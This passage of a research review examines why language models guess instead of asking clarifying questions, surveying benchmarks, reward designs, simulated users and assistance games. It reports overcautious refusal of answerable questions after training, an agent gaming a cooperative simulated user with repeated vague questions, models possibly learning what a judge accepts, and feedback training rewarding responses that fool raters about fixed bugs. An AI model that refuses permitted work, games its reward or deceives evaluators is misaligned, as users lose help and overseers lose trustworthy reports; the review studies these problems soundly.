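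|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 0 | 0.7 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Say "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Say "I don't know" |

This would remove the penalty for admitting doubt but not reward asking. "I don't know" and "Which Alex do you mean?" would both score 0, although only the question can get the report delivered. To reward asking, a test has to supply an answer to the model's question, score what the model does next and deduct points for each question.

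*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores models on whether they ask useful questions, stop at the right time, and work out what the user meant. Models with high accuracy didn't always ask questions well. Llama 4 Scout often identified the right intent but lost points because its conversations were long and inefficient. A benchmark that counted only correct results would reward it for needless questions, so once a model is allowed to ask, the usual scoring can encourage too many questions as well as too few.

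The theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about factual errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error excludes this mistake because it can't be detected from the prompt and response alone. But on a test that gives credit only for correct answers, a model that doesn't know which meaning the grader intends has the same reason to guess as one that doesn't know the answer. On SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, an agent that stops to ask a question and submits no code scores zero.

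It is unclear how much this affects a model's behaviour with users. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, but they don't compare models trained under two scoring systems. They also cite research showing that feedback training has reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions. Feedback training may therefore affect guessing about facts differently from guessing about what a user wants.

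### Training tasks with nobody to ask

Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check applies the same scoring during training. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem 16 times. Six attempts pass the tests, eight fail, and two end with a question to the user. Nobody answers the questions, so those two attempts also fail, and training makes all ten failed attempts less likely. This is appropriate if the problem includes everything the model needs, because the model had no reason to ask. The concern is that the model will also ask less often when a user has left something out.

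Developers can change this by changing the reward. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports on a model trained on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers varied the penalty for declining to answer an answerable question. Without a penalty, the model was best at declining unanswerable questions and giving a clarification, but it also refused many questions it could have answered, and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. A penalty restored much of that accuracy, though no setting was best on every measure.

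These results show that reinforcement learning can produce too much caution as easily as too little. They don't measure whether a model asks what a user means, because a question can be unanswerable without being ambiguous. An equivalent training setup for clarifying questions would include incomplete requests, a simulated user who can supply the missing information, and a penalty for unnecessary questions.

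Reasoning, which developers train largely on checkable problems, may make some models ask less. GPT-5.4-mini asked less with reasoning on questions of fact, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming problems. But GPT-5 did well on HumanAgencyBench both with and without extended thinking. None of these experiments varied the training tasks, so they can't establish whether training on complete problems taught the models not to ask.

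### Other explanations

A model might also learn to guess before any feedback training, from the text it first learns to predict. Written questions are often followed by answers, so a model that continues text in the most probable way would answer too. The Llama results count against this as a complete explanation. Before any fine-tuning, Llama used clarifications in 3.0% of its messages, almost exactly the human rate, though often at different moments from the human supporter. But it was continuing conversations in which people had already been asking each other questions, a pattern that is missing from a single request such as "send the report to Alex".

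Models may also learn to guess from the sample conversations they imitate between pretraining and feedback training. Only 11.8% of the samples in UltraChat, the collection that Shaikh and colleagues used for Mistral, included a question from the assistant. Llama's rate of clarifications fell from 3.0% to 2.2% during this imitation stage, a larger change than DPO or PPO made afterwards. These numbers are too small to establish which stage matters more, but they are a reason not to assume that raters are responsible for the guessing.

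Instructions to the finished model have a much larger effect. Shaikh and colleagues used a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, to tell GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where needed but not to overdo it. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the 28% for human supporters, and clarifications rose from none to 1.2%. The timing of the clarifications agreed with the human supporter's slightly less than chance would predict. A product's instructions can therefore make an assistant ask far more or far less without new training, but this prompt didn't make the model ask at the right times. Instructions can't fully explain guessing either, since many older models rarely asked on HumanAgencyBench, which used no system prompt.

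Some assistants may guess because users dislike questions, in which case training on users' preferences would be working as intended. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether users dislike questions with 180 people, who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

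People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9) and felt that it understood their needs better. Only 17% of them agreed that answering had been an extra effort. They asked for changes based on personal taste for 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group.

However, the researchers had chosen each question from three candidates based on how much the answer should affect the recommendation. Participants were paid for their time and only had to pick one of two options. Someone in a hurry might react differently, especially to a question they have to answer in their own words.

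Participants gave their opinions after seeing the final recommendation, whereas a rater who compares single messages sees only the question. Each participant also used only one version of the assistant, so nobody chose between a question and an immediate answer. The results are therefore compatible with raters undervaluing questions. People may prefer an immediate answer when they compare it with a question, but still be glad after the conversation that the assistant asked.

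Waiting until the end has its own drawback. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For example, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week and told the assistant they would install it themselves. The assistant recommended a lock they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also read for an average of only 55 seconds, compared with 81.

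They accepted more of the correct recommendations too (76% compared with 61%), so the questions seem to have made them less critical in general. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because participants were asked questions or because they saw their own choices reflected in the recommendation. Either way, developers who trained an assistant on satisfaction at the end of a conversation might reward it for asking questions that make users feel understood, even when the answer that follows is wrong.

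## Methods for training models to ask

A developer training a model to ask useful questions can reward what the user receives after answering, the conversation as a whole, or the question alone. Rewarding what the user receives comes closest to the value of information, because a question then scores well only if the user's reply leads to a better result. But someone has to answer each question and the model has to finish each task, thousands of times over. Researchers therefore replace the user with a simulator, and some score the question without finishing the task. REVOIR needs no training because it simulates the user's replies each time it considers a question, while the methods below simulate them in advance.

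### Rewarding what the user gets

Zhang and colleagues suspected that single-turn ratings teach assistants to guess, so they proposed "double-turn preferences", which score an assistant's question by what happens after the user answers it. An example of an ambiguous request is the AmbigQA question about how many sacks Clay Matthews made in his career, which could refer to either of two players.

1. The researchers create one simulated user for each answer, so one wants 69.5 (for Clay Matthews Jr.) and the other wants 91.5 (for Clay Matthews III).
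2. One model proposes six clarifying questions, and another proposes a direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in line with the answer they want.
4. A model reads each reply and gives that user an answer.
5. Each proposal scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. "Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III?" can score 100%. A direct answer can score only 50%, because everyone gets the same number.
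6. The higher-scoring proposal in each pair becomes the preferred one, and a tie between a question and a direct answer goes to the direct answer. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

If the model had asked whether playoff games count, the replies wouldn't have shown which player each user meant. At best one user would have got the right number, the same as with a direct answer, so training would favour answering directly.

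The tie rule discourages questions that gain nothing, but it lets a question win by any margin, however small. In effect, it treats a question as almost no burden on the user. The method also gives each distinct answer equal weight, however few users want it. If a film premiered on one date and reached cinemas on another, a direct answer would score 50% even if nearly everyone who asked wanted the cinema date. Both features make asking look better than it would with real users.

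Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 AmbigQA questions with three base models that were small even for 2024. They scored the answers by F1, which rewards a system for finding the expected answers and penalises it for giving others. They mainly compared the results with those of a model trained in the same way, except that an ordinary reward model, built from single-turn preferences, ranked its questions.

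| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over the ordinary reward model (the paper summarises this as 4–5%). This is reasonable evidence that looking one turn ahead produces better questions. But the models that could choose whether to ask scored 7 to 9 points lower than those that always asked. F1 doesn't penalise asking, so it doesn't reward a model for sparing the user effort.

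The models were less good at judging when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions, close to the 60% that people had labelled ambiguous, but its decisions matched those labels only 53.7% of the time. Asking equally often at random gave 52.1%, and a separately trained classifier reached 59.0%. Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask, but this appears to refer to another measure, based on whether the model answers directly when the question is clear and its answer would be right. On that measure, the Llama 2 version scored 61.9%, random asking 55.4% and the classifier 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues argue that human labels aren't the ideal target, because a model shouldn't ask if it can't use the reply.

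Earlier in the same year, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) also scored questions by their consequences, but for open-ended requests, such as one for a pasta recipe, that have no short list of right answers. GPT-4 was given invented profiles of people and wrote 25,500 ideal responses, one for each pairing of a person with an everyday request. Mistral 7B, the model being trained, had no access to the profiles. For each request, it held ten short conversations with another model that played the person. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal response most probable, trained Mistral on it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat those of the original on 72% of tasks.

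When the researchers trained Mistral on the questions alone, it became worse at answering. They describe the danger as a model that forgets how to respond and always asks questions. They fixed this by adding an answer written by the model itself to the end of each conversation and training on that too. When they used GPT-4's ideal responses instead, the model learned to make things up, probably because those responses used details about the person that never came up in the conversation.

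This prevents a model from only asking, but it doesn't teach the model when a question is unnecessary. The researchers themselves varied the length of the training conversations from one to three questions, and the reward included no penalty for length. One request was for the basics of how quantum computing works, and many people who ask for that would just want an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking their questions by how likely the replies made the right answers, as in STaR-GATE. F1 was 27.2 for Llama 2, 35.9 for Llama 3 and 31.5 for Gemma. All three scores were lower than when they checked whether users got the right answer, though the difference for Llama 3 was small.

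### Rewarding the whole conversation

A question can be worth asking even if its benefit shows up several turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score each of the model's messages by simulating the next few turns and rating the resulting conversation. The score has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and λ sets how heavily length counts against the score. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A clarifying question lowers the score a little by making the conversation longer, but raises it if the work turns out better. If λ is set so that 1,000 tokens lower the score by 0.4, a question and reply totaling 100 tokens lower it by 0.04. The exchange makes up for this penalty if it raises expected task success by more than 0.04.

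This reward is the closest of these to the rule of asking when the value of the information exceeds the burden of asking, but it differs in two ways. The deduction stops growing when it reaches 1, at 2,500 tokens in this example, so more questions after that point add no further penalty. The interactivity bonus also rewards the model for engaging with the user whether or not that helps.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this score, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They compared the model trained with the method that performed best overall to the original model and to the original model instructed to ask questions.

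| | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the finished document to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document writing | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Tokens the model wrote per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The reported improvement in task performance is a relative one, averaging 18.5% over the better of the two baselines. The gains in the table are 2 to 4 points from a low starting level. Interactivity rose much more, as one might expect when the reward includes it directly. The model didn't become more interactive simply by writing more, since it wrote less in each conversation, which also gave users less to read. The model that had only received instructions sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

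Wu and colleagues also compared scores that took later turns into account with scores based only on the model's next message. The forward-looking scores led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity. This supports the argument that raters need to see more than a single turn, although the raters here were also language models.

### Rewarding the question itself

Simulating a conversation is practical when the task is to answer a factual question, but much less so when each trial requires writing a 500-word document or running a coding agent for 30 steps. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of a good question that they can check immediately.

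One method rewards the model for questions that draw out information it doesn't have. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields, such as medicine, law and teaching. They gave the model, Qwen2.5-7B, the goal and the basic facts but hid the recommended procedure and the required format. A question earned 1 point if the simulated user needed at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. The model could ask questions for up to five turns, and then GPT-4o wrote the document.

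When the trained model asked the questions, the documents met 65% of the items on a checklist on average, compared with 51% when GPT-4o asked them and 50% when an untrained Qwen2.5-7B did. GPT-4o wrote every document, so the difference must come from the questions. The advantage varied by subject, as the trained model scored 0.83 in social science and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.54, but in technology they scored 0.53 and 0.52.

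The reward includes no penalty for asking, so only the limit of five turns keeps the number of questions down. The published formula also deducts nothing for asking about the same hidden sentence twice, and it rewards questions that most users would find odd. In one example, a teacher wants a plan for teaching maths to a Year 2 class. The trained model asks how to make a lesson plan that can adapt during a class to how engaged the pupils are and how much they understand. This is practically the question the teacher came with, and a real teacher might reasonably reply that answering it is the assistant's job. The simulated user can answer it because its instructions contain an expert's procedure for writing lesson plans.

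*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that helps users book hotels, restaurants and trains, and rewards it for the form and wording of its questions. The model gets a point for writing out its reasoning and then a clarifying question, both in the required format. It gets further credit if another language model judges the question to be relevant, specific and clear. The reward does not depend on whether the booking succeeds.

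Even so, the share of tasks completed rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above the 44.1% that Claude Sonnet 4 achieved without this training. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, because a well-timed question avoided later confusion. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using DPO to train the model on pairs of conversations with the same goal, in which the version with clarifying questions had succeeded and the version without them had failed. That model completed 45.7% of tasks, and the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error.

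Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions and could lead a model to ask long or repetitive ones. The shorter conversations suggest that this didn't happen in their tests. But the training and test tasks came from the same part of one collection of dialogues, so the results don't show how the model would handle other kinds of requests.

#### Fewer questions about software

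*Asking What Matters*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is more careful about which questions to reward. It introduces CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a software issue and writes all its questions at once. A separate agent then receives the answers and writes the code.

The researchers first estimated how much each kind of information contributed to a coding agent's success by having it attempt 700 issues from which they had removed different details. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure mattered most, followed by guidance on how to implement the fix. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

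*Asking What Matters* then scores each set of questions on four things:

- the share that the issue doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the original issue contains the answer
- how important the requested information is, so that a question about the error counts about five times as much as one about an external reference

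A set that fails one check scores zero on the checks after it. The final reward is the average of the four scores. Each score is a share or an average, so adding a question does not in itself raise the score, and adding a poor one lowers it. By contrast, a reward for each successful question gives the model a reason to use every turn it has.

The table shows the results on 250 issues, with GPT-5 as the simulated user.

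| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5's success rate to within three issues while asking 41% fewer questions, so its benefit is that it saves the user time. By the paper's measure, CLARITI achieved 88% of the agent's success rate with full information. Asking questions recovered 75% of the issues that the agent lost when details were missing.

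For one issue, about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that few bug reporters could supply. For another issue, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, GPT-5 nano asked only questions the issue had already answered, and CLARITI asked nothing.

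It is less clear why the method works. Without the check on whether users could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking no questions. The paper concludes that unanswerable questions harm performance by cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions was 37% with the check and 34% without it, a difference that seems too small to explain the 12-point drop. GPT-5's share was also 37%, so most questions got no useful reply, whichever model asked them.

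The paper also argues that the information people most often leave out isn't what matters most, but its figures conflict. A table lists error information as missing from 65% of badly specified issues and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses the two figures. If the table is right, the argument fails, because people most often leave out the information that matters most.

In all three of these projects, training a model to copy sample conversations or questions, before or instead of using rewards, had little effect. Huang and colleagues' score fell from 0.50 to 0.46, while the success rate rose from 25.6% to 28.8% for SpeakRL and from 22.4% to 24.2% for CLARITI. Copying seems to teach a model what a clarifying question looks like, but not which one to ask.

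### When the penalty is too low or too high

Training can also produce a model that asks too many questions. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) shows unusually clearly how this happens, because it gives the value of every reward and measures unnecessary questions separately.

AskBench is a test built from questions with known answers, mostly in maths and medicine, each altered to make two versions. One version leaves out details. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. The other version adds confident false claims that the model should correct before answering. Each question comes with a list of points the model has to settle, and another language model plays the user and checks them off.

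They trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar altered questions, with these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the last turn: gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn: asks about none of the listed points | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| On the last turn: answers correctly | 1.0 |
| On the last turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
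| On the last turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

The scheme penalises pointless questions, but less than it penalises answering early. Taken literally, it deducts 0.8 from a model that already has everything it needs if the model asks a pointless question before the last turn, and 2.0 if it answers. Every request in the training set also had something wrong with it, so the set contained none that the model should simply have answered.

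The results are what one would expect from these incentives.

| | Untrained | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details: correct answers | 33% | 62% | 62% |
| Missing details: settled every point before answering | 21% | 68% | 81% |
| Missing details: asked again when nothing was left to settle | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| False claims: correct answers | 44% | 63% | 55% |
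| False claims: asked again when nothing was left to settle | 1% | 21% | 46% |
| Vague tasks from another benchmark: asked | 65% | 94% | 100% |
| Clear tasks from another benchmark: answered directly | 100% | 63% | 50% |

Training on missing details and training on false claims each nearly doubled the share of correct answers to questions with missing details. Both also made the model ask unnecessary questions. The model trained on false claims kept doing this in almost half of the conversations about such claims, and gave fewer correct answers there than the model trained on missing details. Better answers therefore did not require the extra questions.

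The two bottom rows come from very few tasks. All the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If those were the counts, the drop from 100% to 63% reflects a change on three of the clear tasks. The drop agrees with the other measures of unnecessary questions, but its size is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious bias that developers can tune to the penalty for asking. Suppose a correct result earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each question loses c. If the answer would settle what the user means, the model should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is greater than c. At c = 0.05, it should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. At c = 0.5, it should never ask when there are only two possible readings, even if they are equally likely. Programming tasks with nobody to answer are the extreme case, because asking a question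 there forfeits the entire reward.

A fixed penalty c for each question can produce the right behaviour only if the reward for the outcome reflects the stakes. If the outcome is scored only as right or wrong, a mistake over a lunch menu reduces the reward as much as leaking a salary review, and the model will learn to ask equally often about both. The training set also needs some clear requests, because otherwise asking no questions is never the best choice.

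### Simulated users and automatic judges

All these methods train on simulated users, and most of the tests use them too. The usual complaint is that simulated users are too patient. Less obviously, they also often have more information than real users.

The simulated user in the tests by Zhang and colleagues knows which answer it is looking for, so its replies can hint at the answer even when they don't contain it. A real user who asks for the Greek word for city state doesn't know that it is *polis*, but the simulated user does. Always asking raised Llama 3's F1 from 19.2 to 31.7 on ambiguous questions and from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions that have only one answer. The other two models improved more on the clear questions than on the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but it seems at least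 as likely that the simulated user gave the models information that a real user wouldn't have.

In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues checked for a related problem by having the simulated person answer from somebody else's profile. The ideal response still became more probable as training went on, though it remained much less probable than with the right profile. This control made it possible to tell that some of what the questions brought out was useful for almost anyone, while the rest was specific to the person.

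A model may also learn to score well with the particular program that judges it. In their main experiment, Acikgoz and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the training conversations, play the user and grade the questions. They also tried having the model being trained grade its own questions. *When and What to Ask* used the same judge to supply the rewards and to score the conversations in the final test.

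Some of that paper's other results are hard to believe. The model trained on false claims improved from 65.3% to 99.2% on a set of medical exam questions, beating Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 30.9% to 78.1%, above GPT-4.1's. Learning to ask and correct users shouldn't give a model of this size so much new knowledge. It may have learned what the judge accepts, or some of the test questions may have been in its training data. Either would also cast doubt on the gains in the conversation tests.

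*Asking What Matters* partly guards against this by using different judges, and issues from different software projects, for training and testing. But the answers still came from the text of the original issue. This may understate what people would provide, because someone who reports a bug can run a command and paste output they left out at first. It may also overstate it, because people may have forgotten what they did or may not reply.

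Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user follows idealised conversational norms and may behave less messily than people do. It also starts with a fixed goal, so none of the rewards based on hidden information would favour a question that helped somebody realise what they wanted.

There is less evidence from people. Huang and colleagues had three people with graduate-level backgrounds compare 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of cases and o3-mini's in 20%. For the resulting outlines, the figures were 50% and 22%. But they only read the questions and didn't answer them, and they were told to favour questions that would inspire creative thinking in a brainstorming session. Somebody who wants a lesson plan by tomorrow can still find such questions tiresome.

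Wu and colleagues tested their model, CollabLLM, with 201 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers wrote documents with the help of an assistant and didn't know whether it was CollabLLM or a model without the special training. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. In their comments, workers said that the other assistants passively agreed with them and that CollabLLM offered useful questions and suggestions.

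The time saved is stronger evidence than satisfaction, because it suggests that the questions took less effort than they prevented. In the experiment with smart locks and trips to New York, people who had answered questions were more satisfied even though they accepted more faulty recommendations. Many people writing a document also haven't decided what they want, so they are unusually likely to welcome questions. The trial shows that people can prefer an assistant trained like CollabLLM. Because that training also rewarded engagement and shorter conversations, the trial doesn't show how much of the preference is due to the clarifying questions. It also doesn't show how the assistant would do with someone whose request was already clear.

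## Assistance games as a way to train language models

CollabLLM and similar methods change the reward in ordinary language-model training, while Laidlaw and colleagues started from the theory of assistance games. They built a game far larger than earlier ones and trained an assistant to play it well. The game takes place in Minecraft and uses no language model, but they outline how developers could train a chat assistant in the same way.

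### A house that only the human can see

A human player builds a house and the assistant helps. The human sees a blueprint of the finished house, which is θ in this game, but the assistant doesn't. The building space has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain a point for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose a point for each change that takes it further away.

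Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10^400. The assistant can still infer a lot about the goal because houses follow patterns. For example, once the human has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the decorations.

If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a given spot with probability p, placing it there gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is positive only if p is above 50%, so an assistant that knows little about the house should mostly wait and watch. Watching is its only way to learn, because the game has no messages. The experiment can therefore test whether an assistant infers, waits and accepts corrections, but not whether it asks.

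### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, an algorithm that developers also use in feedback training. The assistant plays many games with a simulated human, and PPO makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The first assistant trained this way built 0% of the house.

They think the reward was too noisy. The human's moves also earn and lose points, so the assistant may make a good move just as the human makes a bad one. Even a sensible guess about the house will sometimes be wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to build almost nothing.

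Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves and adding training toward correct blocks raised the share of the house it built to 7.2%. But a game with separate rewards is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that separate rewards could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant in Minecraft knows neither what the human will do next nor which moves will earn points, since both depend on the blueprint. It therefore uses a neural network that takes the game so far and produces four outputs:

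- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each move the human might make next
- an estimate of the points still to come
- a probability for each move the assistant could make itself

The first output lets the program estimate the reward for a move without seeing the blueprint, by averaging over the possible houses:

expected reward = Σ_θ p(θ | game so far) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

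If a position has an 80% chance of being wood, placing wood there earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. To choose a move, the program runs a search that simulates many continuations, drawing the human's moves from the second output. After a batch of games, training adjusts the predictions toward the real blueprints and the moves the human made. It also adjusts the network's own choice of moves toward the ones the search rated highest.

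With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house. The human made 158 changes to the building, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair finished more of the house. The network needed to search ahead during training, but the assistant did just as well with the search switched off afterwards. That would be useful for a chat assistant, since simulating whole conversations before every message is slow.

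### Results with simulated and real players

To find a realistic partner for training, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans with recordings of five people. After three minutes, the people had built an average of 25% of the house. Simulated humans that only maximised their points had built about 80%, and those that only imitated the recordings about 10%. They chose a combination that had built 26%. It looks ahead for good moves but favours the ones people tend to make.

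They then compared three ways of training the assistant with this partner. "Predicts the human" resembles a code-completion tool, which continues the user's work when it is confident. "Imitates an expert" corresponds to the supervised stage of training a chat model.

| Assistant | House finished | Changes made by the human | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
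| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break similar ones.

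This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to act well when it is unsure which of a very large number of goals a user has. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current training methods, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. The researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of those sessions.

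They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full feedback training. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether one step left is better than one step up. They note that imitation alone often comes close to feedback training in language models, but it is unknown whether that holds in Minecraft.

### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest two versions for language models, one for general chat and one for coding.

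| Part of the game | Minecraft | Chat assistant | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Moves and changes to blocks | Messages | Messages, including code |
| θ | The blueprint | A written description of a task | Tests the code should pass |
| Prior | A collection of houses | A large collection of task descriptions | A collection of programming tasks |
| Human | A model based on recorded players | A language model told to act as a person with this task | The same |
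| Reward | Correct changes minus wrong ones | Another language model judges whether the conversation completed the task | The tests |

If the reward comes at the end and the first message leaves out something important, the assistant has a reason to ask. In the Alex case, the hidden description would name the second Alex in 30% of training conversations, and an assistant that always guessed the first Alex would fail in all of them.

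They also expect less deception. In feedback training, a response that convinces the rater a bug is gone can score as well as one that fixes it. Under the recipe, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the simulated user if the judge checks the result against the task. In the coding version, the user might not know about some of the tests, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed. This protection works only if the judge is harder to fool than the user.

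### Attempts to carry it out

Parts of the method existed before Laidlaw and colleagues described it, including the simulated user and judge model that Wu and colleagues used for CollabLLM. The coding version closely resembles *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier. In the *SWEET-RL* tasks, the assistant gets a rough description of a Python function and can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated user who can see a finished version of the function. The assistant succeeds only if its own code passes ten hidden tests.

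Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.9% of these tasks without a conversation and 22.4% with one. Training raised this to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. During training, a second model, the critic, scores each of the assistant's messages and can see the finished code. If that code rounds prices down, the critic should be able to recognise a question about rounding as useful. An assistant trained with a critic that couldn't see the code solved only 31.2%. The published success rates don't show how much of the improvement came from better questions and how much from better programming.

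*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the chat version. A language model summarised what each user wanted in several hundred thousand real conversations with ChatGPT models. A simulated user received one summary at a time and talked with the assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, for up to five rounds. Two judge models, which also saw the summary, scored each conversation from 0 to 10.

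Suh and colleagues compared simulated users for training assistants. When they only instructed a language model to play the user, training raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people who used the assistant for writing tasks preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned the simulated user on real people's messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58.1% of the time. The comparisons involved 283 people in total.

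Laidlaw and colleagues mention fine-tuning on real chats as a possible addition to their method, and these results suggest it may be essential, at least for small models. Replacing the simulated user with a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant. The preferences and benchmark scores don't show whether the better assistant asked more questions or just wrote better drafts.

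*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports a more basic failure, in which the simulated user was so cooperative that it treated a vague question, such as whether it had anything to add, as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The agent soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. This was a good strategy with that user, so the fault lay in the model of the human. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

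Other projects change the reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for informative questions to the reward for the final answer. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, estimates how much each question raises the probability of the known correct answer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from an outside judge with rewards from the simulated user. The simulated user's rewards produced better assistants and needed much less computing, but using them removes the separate check that is supposed to make fooling the user pointless.

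Two groups apply the theory to language models without training them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this with REVOIR because, they say, existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can change during the conversation. For example, a user might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add that the cake should serve 12 and contain no dairy. A language model proposes sets of goals and compares them in pairs. Each set's share of the points from these comparisons is used to estimate its plausibility.

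No published project appears to have trained a language model with the full assistance-game method and then compared it, with real users, to an assistant trained on single-turn preferences. The separate parts of the method work to varying degrees, but it is still unclear whether combining them would work better than feedback training.

### Three kinds of doubt

If someone carries out the recipe and the resulting assistant asks good questions, it would be natural to call the assistant uncertain about what its user wants, but it could be uncertain about at least three different things.

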